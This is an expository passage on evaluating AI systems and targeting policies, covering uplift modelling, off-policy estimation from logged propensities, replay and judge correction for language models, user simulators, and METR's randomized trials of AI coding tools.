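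According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*, targeting the customers most sensitive to the offer, instead of those at highest risk of leaving, lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the riskiest customers made more of them leave. Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, explains that the offers were assigned at random, but the comparison between targeting rules was simulated using data from the two experiments. The result is therefore good evidence that risk and sensitivity differ, but weaker evidence of how much a company would gain by switching rules.

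Dissatisfaction may explain why a customer's risk of leaving is a poor guide to whom to target. The analytics company Stochastic Solutions argued that the customers most likely to leave also tend to be the most dissatisfied, and so may be the hardest to win over. *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) similarly found that online subscribers with the lowest predicted chance of staying reacted badly to retention messages. At the other extreme, an offer is wasted on a customer who would have stayed anyway. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) puts this waste at $15.52 per subscriber for one newspaper's discount.

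### Reminding students to renew their financial aid

Athey, Keleher and Spiess tested both approaches on students at community colleges of the City University of New York. American students have to renew their applications for federal aid every year. In 2017 a lottery assigned half of 25,167 students to receive texts and emails reminding them to renew by a priority deadline. The reminders raised the share who renewed in time from 37% to 43%, an increase of 6.4 percentage points (standard error 0.6).

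The researchers then asked how much of that gain the university would keep if it could remind only half of the students.

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to renew without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Those with the largest effects, according to a simpler model | 75% |

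Texting the students who seemed to need help most worked less well than texting students at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text is unlikely to persuade students who are unlikely to renew, but works on those already close to renewing. Texting the students most likely to renew worked fairly well, although some of them would have renewed without a reminder.

The simpler model first predicts each student's chance of renewing without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, β, to everyone's log-odds:

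log-odds of renewing = α(x) + β × (1 if reminded, otherwise 0).

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A fixed step on this scale changes the probability most for students near 50% and least for those near 0% or 100%. With β = 0.25, for example, a reminder raises a 50% chance by 6.2 points, a 5% chance by 1.3 and a 95% chance by 1.1. The causal forest had to estimate this pattern from noisy comparisons, whereas the simpler model described the effect with one number. In simulations with much larger differences between students, the forest did best.

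The forest ranked students usefully but exaggerated the differences between them. When Athey and colleagues tested it on students it had not learned from, a predicted difference of ten points between two students corresponded to a real difference of roughly five and a half to eight. Whether a student had dropped out by the time of the reminders also captured much of the variation, with dropouts responding less. An operator should look for a simple rule like this before building a complicated model.

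The 75% comes from repeatedly training the model on nine tenths of the students and testing it on the remaining tenth, so no student's data shaped the rule that was tested on them. But nobody ran a new trial of the rule, and the results may not carry over to other colleges. The university also had little reason to target its reminders. Texts are cheap, and the study found no sign that they discouraged anyone, so reminding every student would have kept the whole gain.

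### When predicting risk is the better choice

Ranking by risk can be right when a treatment reduces everyone's risk by about the same proportion. If a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, it lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points and a 4% risk by one. Yadlowsky and colleagues note that hospitals often have far more data for predicting risk than for estimating effects, so a risk score may produce the better ranking even though it doesn't estimate the treatment's effect.

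Estimating uplift takes much more data than estimating an outcome. The company can estimate how often staff solve a certain kind of ticket from all its old records of that kind, but it can estimate uplift only from tickets in an experiment, and it needs even more of those to compare the uplift of two kinds. With 10,000 customers in each group, the minimum detectable effect was 1.8 points for the average uplift. For a difference in uplift between two halves of the customers, it is 3.6 points, and the company would need four times as many customers to detect a difference of 1.8 points.

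The student-aid trial shows the danger of assuming that the people at highest risk gain the most. An experiment too small to support an uplift model can still test that assumption. The company only has to compare the effect on the tickets its risk score ranks highest with the effect on the rest, which takes one estimate instead of hundreds.

### Mistaking luck for uplift

Suppose the agent lowers the share of solved problems by one percentage point for every kind of customer. The company divides its 20,000 customers into 50 segments, with 200 people from each group in every segment. The standard error in each segment is about 4.6 points, so by chance the best segment will typically show a gain of about nine points and the worst a loss of about eleven. If the company then uses the agent only in the five segments with the best results, it will expect a gain of about seven points there, but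 the agent will still lower the share of solved problems by one point.

This is another case of the winner's curse, and splitting the customers corrects it here too. But one split isn't enough if the team tries 100 models and reports the one with the best Qini curve on the test customers, because it has then used those customers to choose a model as well. *Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling* (2024) shows that the Qini curve varies considerably when researchers repeat the same experiment.

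Readers can spot some exaggerated results with simple arithmetic. *Segment Discovery* (2024) reports that messaging 6.5% of an online business's customers raised retention by 3.9% compared with messaging nobody. If that figure covers all customers, retention among the customers messaged must have risen by about 60% of the average rate, or 42 percentage points if 70% of customers normally stay. Few messages could have so large an effect, so the true gain is probably much smaller.

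### Uplift on the wrong outcome

An uplift model finds whoever responds most on the outcome it learns from. The company could easily train one on fast closing, its KPI.

| Kind of ticket (invented figures) | Effect on closing within an hour | Effect on staying solved |
|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | +10 points | +5 points |
| Disputes | +50 points | −15 points |
| Out-of-hours requests | +35 points | +25 points |

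If the agent can take only a fifth of tickets, this model will send it disputes, which staff take longest to close. The share of tickets closed within an hour will rise by ten points, but the share of problems that stay solved will fall by three. Sending the agent a random fifth of tickets would have lowered the share that stay solved by only 0.2 points. A more accurate model of the KPI would make this worse, because it would find the disputes more reliably.

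When the goal takes too long to measure, a team can estimate uplift on a surrogate index instead, as *Targeting for long-term outcomes* does for newspaper subscribers. This is better than targeting clicks or renewals next week, but any error in the index then affects who is chosen as well as the estimate of the average. The invented company's index was based on fast closing, so it would have sent the disputes to the agent too.

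### Effects that drift

Uplift depends on the alternative as well as the system. If the company hires a night shift that solves 80% of out-of-hours requests, the agent's effect on those requests changes from +25 points to −5, even though the agent is as good as before. Uplift also changes as customers, products and the agent change. *Learning from Many Experiments* (Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer, 2026) analyses many marketing experiments together to separate how much effects vary with the customer, the campaign's design and its timing. A single experiment can't separate these because it has one design and takes place at one time.

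Once every dispute goes to staff, the company no longer learns how well a newer version of the agent would handle disputes, just as it learned nothing about the refund requests its fraud filter refused. The remedy is again to send a small random share of disputes to the agent and record each dispute's probability of being sent there. If the company sends 5% of disputes to the agent, which is 2.5% of all tickets, and the agent's effect on disputes is still −15 points, the overall share of solved problems falls by less than 0.4 points.

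## Estimating from logs what another policy would have done

An operator that assigns cases at random and records the probability of each assignment can also use those records to estimate how an untried rule would have performed. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. A policy is any rule, such as a model, that chooses an action in each situation, and the logging policy is the one that produced the records.

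If the hypothetical agent offers a customer troubleshooting, nobody finds out whether a refund would have solved the problem. The company can still estimate what refunds would do for customers on average, as long as the agent offered refunds to some similar customers.

### Weighting each ticket by its propensity

Suppose the agent draws lots on each of 1,000 tickets about faulty appliances.

| Offer (invented figures) | Propensity | Tickets | Solved |
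|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting | 0.8 | 800 | 540 |
| Refund | 0.2 | 200 | 160 |

The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took. The agent solved 700 of the 1,000 tickets, or 70%, and the company wants to know how many it would have solved by always offering a refund. The agent offered a refund with probability 0.2 and troubleshooting otherwise, so each refunded ticket represents five tickets, itself and four that got troubleshooting. The agent solved 160 of the refunded tickets, so the estimate for always offering a refund is 160/0.2 = 800 of the 1,000 tickets, or 80%.

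This method is inverse-propensity weighting. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the general formula:

estimate = (1/n) × sum over tickets of [ν(a|x)/μ(a|x)] × r.

Here x is what the agent knew about the ticket, a is the action it took, and r is the outcome, which is 1 if the problem was solved. The propensity is μ(a|x), and ν(a|x) is the probability that the new policy would have taken the same action. For "always refund", the weight ν/μ is 1/0.2 = 5 on refunded tickets and 0 on the rest.

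The formula works because the propensity cancels out. An action enters the log with probability μ and is then weighted by ν/μ, so on average it contributes μ × (ν/μ) × r = ν × r, which is what it would contribute under the new policy.

In this example the company could have skipped the weights, since 160 of 200 is already 80%. The weights matter when the agent favours some customers. Suppose it offered refunds more often for small appliances:

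| Appliance (invented figures) | Tickets | Propensity of refund | Refunds | Solved by refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | 0.3 | 150 | 135 |
| Large | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 25 |

Refunds again solved 160 of 200 problems, or 80%, but the weighted estimate is (135/0.3 + 25/0.1)/1,000, or 70%. The raw rate is too high because most refunds went to owners of small appliances, who are easier to satisfy with money.

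### How much evidence the log contains

A log of 1,000 tickets contains much less than 1,000 tickets' worth of evidence about a policy that mostly acts differently. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights).

When every refund has a propensity of 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000²/5,000 = 200. It falls to 150 when the propensities are 0.3 and 0.1, because a few tickets with a weight of 10 have a large influence.

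The plain weighted estimate is less precise than an effective sample of 200 suggests. Its standard error is 5.8 points, because the number of refunds also varies by chance. If the lottery had produced 220 refunds and 176 of them had worked, the estimate would have been 88%, even though refunds still worked 80% of the time. The self-normalised estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tickets. It gives 80% in both cases, with a standard error of 2.8 points, the same as for an ordinary sample of 200. It has a slight bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

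The company can calculate the effective sample size before it looks at any outcomes. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) uses it to rank estimates in advance by how likely they are to be unreliable.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

In the direct method, the company trains a model to predict the outcome of each action on each ticket, then averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would take. This method doesn't use propensities. It uses every ticket and usually gives a steadier estimate than weighting, but any error in the model's predictions carries over into the estimate. A model that leaves out appliance size would predict that refunds solve 80% of problems, when the true figure is 70%. Dudík and colleagues point out that such a model also learns mostly from what the old policy did, so it may be least accurate about the actions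 the new policy would favor.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct them:

estimate = average over tickets of [predicted outcome under the new policy + (ν/μ) × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)].

The model that gives every refund an 80% chance of solving the problem predicts 120 solved problems among small appliances. The log contains 135, so the error is +15, which becomes +50 after division by 0.3. Among large appliances, the model predicts 40 and the log contains 25, so the error is −15, which becomes −150 after division by 0.1. The total correction is −100 over 1,000 tickets, which lowers the estimate from 80% to the correct 70%.

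The opposite mistake is also harmless. If the company wrongly believes every refund had a propensity of 0.2, but its model correctly predicts 90% for small appliances and 50% for large ones, the model's errors average zero, so no correction is needed.

| Method | Estimate for "always refund" (true value 70%) |
|---|---|
| Success rate of past refunds | 80% |
| Weighting, correct propensities | 70% |
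| Direct method, model ignores size | 80% |
| Doubly robust, either the model or the propensities correct | 70% |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 80% |

Dudík and colleagues acknowledge that neither input is usually perfect in practice. The estimator's bias depends on the product of the two errors, so it is small if both are small. The estimator is a sensible default, but it can't make up for evidence missing from the log.

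### What has to be in the log

Weighting requires correct propensities, and the safest way to get them is to record each one when the system acts. A language model's choices are often partly random, but the probability that it will offer a refund is unknown because it could word the offer in countless ways. The company could estimate that probability by rerunning the same version many times on the same ticket. It is simpler to choose the offer at random outside the model, tell the model which offer to make, and save the probability.

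The choice must also not depend on anything missing from the log that affects the outcome. If staff can override the lottery and give refunds to the angriest customers, the log will show a propensity of 0.2 for people who were nearly certain to get one. Angry customers are harder to satisfy, so refunds will look worse than they are, and weighting by the wrong probabilities won't remove this confounding.

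The last requirement is overlap. The logging policy must give a probability above zero to every action that the new policy might take in the same situation (*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, 2020). If the agent has never offered a replacement appliance, its log contains no evidence on how well replacements work.

A deterministic system, which always does the same thing in the same situation, has no overlap with any policy that would act differently. Suppose the agent refunds every small appliance and troubleshoots every large one. Refunds solve 450 of the 500 small-appliance problems, and the company again asks about refunding everybody. Plain weighting gives 45%, because it counts every large-appliance ticket as a failure. Self-normalised weighting gives 90%, because it ignores those tickets. The true figure is still 70%, and more tickets wouldn't bring either estimate closer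 to it.

The average weight is a more useful check for this problem than the effective sample size. It should be close to 1, but in this log it is 0.5 because half the tickets had no chance of a refund. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem, since it is 500 here, which looks better than the 200 in the valid example.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) explains that logs from a fixed rule still provide some evidence about cases near the rule's cutoff. If the agent refunds appliances that cost up to $50, the company can compare a $49 kettle with a $51 one, but this is little help with a $900 washing machine. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing methods "fail drastically" on logs from fixed rules, and instead uses the natural randomness in people's clicks. That works for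 lists of search results, but a support agent has no similar source of randomness.

### Adding a little randomness

The company can make its log usable for these estimates by reversing its rule on a random 5% of tickets, much as it could release a few blocked refund requests. If half of 10,000 tickets are for large appliances, about 250 of those will get refunds. The estimate for "always refund" then has an effective sample size of about 950 and a standard error of about 1.7 points. The company has to treat 500 customers in a way it thinks is worse, but it can then use the same log to evaluate any other mixture of refunds and troubleshooting.

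When there are many possible actions, the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on which ones the system tries. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a service that recommends one of 10,000 items, and evaluated a policy that picks among the ten best. If the service chooses uniformly at random, only about one recommendation in 1,000 is among those ten. Each of those recommendations gets a weight of 1,000, so with 1,000 observations the estimate is often 0% or 100%. When the service instead chose among the ten items that a rough model rated highest, 1,000 observations were as informative as 100,000 uniformly random ones.

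The rough model may leave out an item the new policy would choose. Douglas and colleagues call this a trade-off between reward and coverage. They prove that choosing items uniformly at random is safest when the operator knows nothing about the future policy or which items work. For most companies, they suggest a "soft-greedy" policy, which usually picks items that look good but gives others some chance. Under such a policy, the invented company would concentrate its experiments on offers it might seriously consider adopting.

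### Why long tasks defeat weighting

A refund is one decision, but an agent that diagnoses a fault, looks up an order, books a repair and writes to the customer makes many. The weight for the whole task is the product of the weights for its steps:

weight = (ν₁/μ₁) × (ν₂/μ₂) × … × (ν_H/μ_H),

where H is the number of steps. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) explains that the error can grow exponentially with H.

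Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one the old agent had a 0.2 chance of doing what the new agent would do. The chance that a logged task matches the new agent's choices at every step is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A company with a million logged tasks would most likely have no match, and its estimate would be zero. If one task did match, it would get a weight of almost ten million.

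Small changes are much easier to evaluate. If the old agent would make the new agent's choice 90% of the time at each step, about 35% of ten-step tasks match throughout. If the two policies differ only in the final offer, the first nine ratios are all 1, and the company can use the simple refund calculation again. An entirely new model is harder to evaluate. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *AGENT-RISK* that one reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so the old log could not be used to estimate its results.

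Language models have the same problem within a single reply, because they choose each token (a word or part of a word) in turn. *VESPO* (2026) describes how small differences per token multiply into extreme weights for long replies. If a new model is 2% less likely than the old one to choose each token of a 300-token reply, that reply's weight is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.002. If it is 2% more likely to choose each token of another 300-token reply, that reply's weight is about 380. The second reply therefore counts about 160,000 times as much as the first.

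The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve this problem. In most samples, nearly all the weights are close to zero, so the estimate is little more than the outcome model's uncorrected prediction. Very occasionally, a sample contains a huge weight that dominates the estimate. Many companies can't calculate the weights at all, because they rent a language model from a supplier that doesn't reveal its token probabilities.

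### Evaluating decisions instead of words

An operator can avoid token probabilities by evaluating a few recorded decisions instead of the wording of replies. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this with a health coach built on a language model. Seven students used the coach for several days and rated 280 of its replies. The researchers compared policies that differed in when the coach should use a tool, such as a web search or a program that analyses the user's data.

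Always using a tool scored highest on the combined measure, at 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. But among users who knew little about health and were confident in their own abilities, it appeared to lower satisfaction by an estimated 1.4 standard deviations.

The pilot is a useful demonstration, but it can't show which policy is better. The two intervals overlap, and the seven people were divided into four types, typically with only one or two people each, so a difference between types may just be a difference between individuals. The ranking also depends on how the combined measure weights its parts. The policy of never using a tool scored higher on the unweighted objective measure (0.328 against 0.229) and slightly higher on estimated satisfaction.

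The coach had not recorded its propensities either, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them from the log. If the coach used tools mainly for difficult questions, and their model didn't fully capture difficulty, the comparison is confounded. They also evaluated each turn separately and don't claim an unbiased estimate of the outcome of a whole course of coaching.

### Replaying models and scoring their replies

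Language models are easier to evaluate from logs than most other systems because a company can save a customer's request and later run another model on it to see what that model would have written. The logs don't show how the customer would have responded to that text.

When users choose their own model, ordinary usage logs are a poor guide to what another policy would have done. Suppose one model writes short summaries and another writes long ones. Half of all readers approve of 90% of the short summaries and 50% of the long ones, and the other half have the reverse preference. If everyone picks the model they prefer, both models will have an approval rate of 90% in the log, whereas random assignment would give both a rate of 70%.

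Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small randomised experiment combined with replay is enough to recover each model's true value. The experiment assigns models at random and records how people judge the replies. From this the operator learns a scoring rule, which gives the expected outcome for a particular reply to a particular request. It then replays each model on saved requests and averages the scores:

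value of a model = average, over requests and the model's replies to them, of the expected outcome.

This result doesn't require the large log of self-chosen models. The log can only make the estimate more precise, and no amount of it can replace the experiment.

The theorem assumes that the replay reproduces everything that affected the original reply, including retrieved documents. It also assumes that models affect the outcome only through what they write, which would be false if one model were much slower than the others. The requests must come from the same population as in the experiment. The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, so a company can't use it to skip testing a new one.

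Jin and Syrgkanis tested ways to combine the data on 20 models' summaries of news articles. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the recommended model fell short of the best one.

| Average shortfall, with 2,000 log entries | 20 randomised ratings | 200 randomised ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment alone | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Best method that also used the log | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

The log helped when randomised ratings were very scarce, but not once there were 200. The differences are small, and a few thousandths may be chance. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so the log's size shouldn't affect it, yet its shortfall with 20 ratings changed to 0.0140 in the runs with a larger log. Using the log alone did about as well as the best combination, which suggests that the confounding built into this test was mild. The summaries were real, but Jin and Syrgkanis created both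 the "log" and the "experiment" by resampling them.

In a similar test on software repairs, the best method depended on what counted as success. Signals such as the size of a repair accounted for about 35% of the variation in a score based on tidiness, but only 8% in a score that gave the most weight to whether the repair worked. Learning from those signals in the log helped with the first score and hurt with the second. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised test before deciding whether to deploy.

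For agents, the most restrictive assumption is that each use consists of a single round. Suppose a new version of the invented agent opens by asking for a photograph of the fault. The old log contains the customer's answer to a different question, so it doesn't show whether the customer would have sent a photograph or lost patience and left. Replay can produce the new agent's first message, but not the conversation that would have followed.

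### Correcting a judge with old ratings

Another common situation is that people have rated an old model's replies, and the operator has only a language model's judgments of the new one's. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use the old ratings to correct the judge:

estimate = judge's average score for the new replies + weighted average of (human score − judge's score) for the old replies.

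The method calculates the weights without using token probabilities. It converts each request and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then weights the old replies so that, as a group, they resemble the new ones as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the least total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other.

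Xiang and colleagues estimated how often people would prefer a model's answers to those of its competitors, using two public collections of human preferences. The table gives the average error in percentage points when a group of small language models acted as the judge.

| Model evaluated | Doubly robust | Judge with unweighted correction | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
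| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet mixed with human answers | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |

The new method did best in all four cases. However, its error for Claude varied by about eight points between repeats, so its lead there is uncertain. An error of five or ten points is acceptable for ruling out a poor model, but far too large for the invented company, which needs to detect a difference of about one point.

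The method assumes overlap in meaning instead of wording, which is much easier to satisfy. It also assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar texts. This second assumption could fail badly on safety, because "unplug the machine first" and "you needn't unplug the machine first" may have nearly the same embedding. If people rated only the safe version, their ratings would be of little use for estimating the judge's errors on the dangerous one. Xiang and colleagues evaluated single replies and left longer conversations to future work.

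### Simulating the rest of the task

To evaluate a new agent on a whole task offline, an operator needs something to respond to the agent's actions. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator trained on logged tasks. The agent acts, the simulator generates what the agent would see next, and this repeats until the task ends. A separate part of the simulator predicts the reward at each step.

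They tested it on agents that answer questions, do simple science experiments, carry out household tasks in a text game and shop on a simulated website. The old and new agents differed so much that the weights for whole tasks spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The simulator's ranking of agents had an average correlation of +0.82 with their true ranking, where +1 is perfect. Plain weighting averaged −0.61 and the doubly robust estimator −0.15.

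The simulator clearly beat the older methods, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six rankings compared five versions of one agent, which took random actions 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Companies usually have to choose between two competent agents. With only five versions, the rankings are also uncertain. For one household agent, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to +1.00. Even a correct ranking doesn't give a success rate, so a company couldn't tell from it whether the better agent would beat its staff.

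A learned simulator depends on the log containing enough examples of what happens after the new agent's actions. If the old agent never asked for photographs, the simulator's predictions of how customers would react are guesses. One wrong guess can lead the agent into a situation that would never occur, and later errors build on it. Liu and colleagues give no bound on the total error. Their simulator also favours next observations that fit the new agent's likely later actions. This improved the rankings, but real websites don't adapt to an agent's plans, so it might make some agents look better than they are.

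Many developers instead ask a general-purpose language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators were too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs. Just 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators also tended to give all the relevant details at once. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator alone could change an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

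The people in Zhou and colleagues' study were paid to play customers, so real customers may differ even more. The choice of outcome also mattered, because people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had marked as failures. Making the simulated customers perfectly realistic would not have corrected that check.

The invented company could test a simulator against a known live result. It might train the simulator without data from the spring version of its agent, then use it to predict the share of problems that version solved. If the prediction is 78% and the true figure was 70%, the simulator isn't accurate enough. The company should also check how well the simulator predicts the difference between two past versions, because a simulator that is always eight points too high could still rank them correctly. Passing these tests wouldn't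 guarantee accuracy for a new agent that behaves very differently. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating some easy and some hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

### When logs are enough

An operator can rely on logs if the system already took the actions in question with known probabilities and the effective sample is large enough for the decision. The operator should also choose the new policy on one part of the log and evaluate it on another, to avoid the winner's curse.

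The refund log meets this standard for a large effect. It implies that always offering refunds would raise the share of problems solved by ten percentage points over the current policy, give or take about five. To estimate the success rate of refunds to within one percentage point either way, the company would need an effective sample of about 6,100, or roughly 31,000 tickets at a propensity of 0.2.

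| Proposed change | What the company can learn without a new experiment |
|---|---|
| Make an existing offer more or less often | An estimate with an interval, if it recorded the propensities |
| Make an offer the agent has never made | Only a model's guess |
| Use a new model for single replies | Which candidates look poor |
| Use a new agent for long tasks | A rough ranking, if the simulator has passed a test against live results |

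The company needs an experiment before it decides to deploy any of the last three changes. It also needs one when a policy would change how customers behave. For example, a log in which a fifth of customers got refunds can't show how many people would falsely report a fault once they learned that the company refunds everybody.

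## What trials of AI assistants and agents have found

Trials of AI assistants have often found clear gains on measures that can be taken quickly, such as the quality of a clinician's notes, and smaller or uncertain gains on the outcome the operator wanted. More recently, it has become hard to form comparison groups in trials of coding tools, because people who rely on AI increasingly refuse to work without it.

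### METR's first study

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, ran its first trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

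Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When they could use AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers had to define each task before the toss because AI can inflate looser measures of output. Someone with AI might write longer code that does the same job, or split one change into three. A count of lines or changes would then rise although nobody had done more work. METR instead measured

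change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The time included any corrections that reviewers asked for, so it was close to the real goal of finished, accepted code.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
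| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would take about 119 with it, and the developers believed it took about 80.

The slowdown is now a historical result. Its confidence interval only just excludes zero, the developers knew their code unusually well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed, but they could not fully rule out that the experiment itself had slowed people down. For anyone running a trial today, the gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured matters more than the slowdown, because they had just done the work and were still, on average, wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

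### METR's second study

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted over 800 tasks from 143 projects. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and judged them unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Interval |
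|---|---|---|
| First study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but neither is statistically significant. METR (2026) thinks the true saving was probably larger, mainly because of who and what was missing from the data.

Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. These developers probably expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

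Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. This also happened to some extent in the first study. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk a "no AI" assignment.

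Developers left some of their submitted tasks unfinished when random assignment ruled out using AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If the unfinished tasks would have taken longer than the others, the completed ones make work without AI look faster than it was.

Newer tools also made it harder to measure the time spent on a task. A developer who sets an agent to work on one task often turns to another while waiting, and it is unclear how many minutes to count for each. This could make AI look better or worse, depending on how developers recorded their time.

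AI also changed what people worked on. Some developers chose tasks that suited agents, and some wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI. Saving five hours on a task is worth less than five hours if nobody would have done the task without AI.

METR describes its estimates as a likely lower bound on the benefit. That is reasonable for the missing people and tasks if the developers were right about where AI helps most. The first study is a reason to doubt their judgement, but some evidence supports it. The blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving, compared with 6% overall. TFD also estimated a 25% speed-up for the developer who gained most, but the best result among 57 people is usually partly due to luck.

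### How withheld tasks hide a benefit

Suppose the invented appliance company tests a coding assistant on its own programmers, who have 100 tasks to do.

| Invented figures | Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fixes to familiar code | 60 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| New features that suit AI | 40 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Doing everything by hand would take 320 hours, and doing everything with AI would take 206, a saving of 36%. If the programmers dread writing new features by hand and so submit only ten of them to the trial, it will show a saving of 14%. If they submit no new features, it will show that AI makes work 5% slower.

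Each coin toss is fair and the groups are comparable, so the trial correctly measures the effect on the tasks it contains. But those are no longer the tasks the company cares about. Adding more programmers would not help if they withheld the same kind of work from the trial.

Unfinished tasks cause a separate error. Suppose the programmers submit ten features and the toss assigns five to be done without AI. If nobody finishes those five and the company leaves them out, the 14% saving would appear as a 4% slowdown. The company could avoid this by measuring the share of tasks finished within, say, a week, and counting every task in the group the toss assigned it to.

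### What METR tried next

METR listed six other ways to study the question. None of them avoids every problem.

| Design | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people should accept working without AI | They cost more and cover a short period |
| One fixed task for everybody | Nobody can withhold tasks | The task may not resemble ordinary work |
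| A lottery over developers, who use AI for everything or nothing | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of how people use AI | Nobody has to give it up | Heavy users differ from light users |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and again nobody gives up AI | People misjudge the effect |
| Tests of what agents can do alone | Easy to repeat | Good scores may not carry over to real work |

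METR has since published results from two of these. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that they worked three times as fast with AI, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but not need the dashboard much. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first study. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the figures are better evidence of keen users' beliefs than of AI's actual effects.

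The second result comes from a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot can't measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI, and it covers only one task.

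Evidence from inside AI companies could help, but outsiders often can't see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### More code and about as much software

Larger studies without random assignment suggest that speed on individual tasks may not be what limits a company's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and changes submitted for review by 23%. The number of finished pieces of work, which firms count once the code is in use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the bottleneck had apparently moved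 from writing code to checking it.

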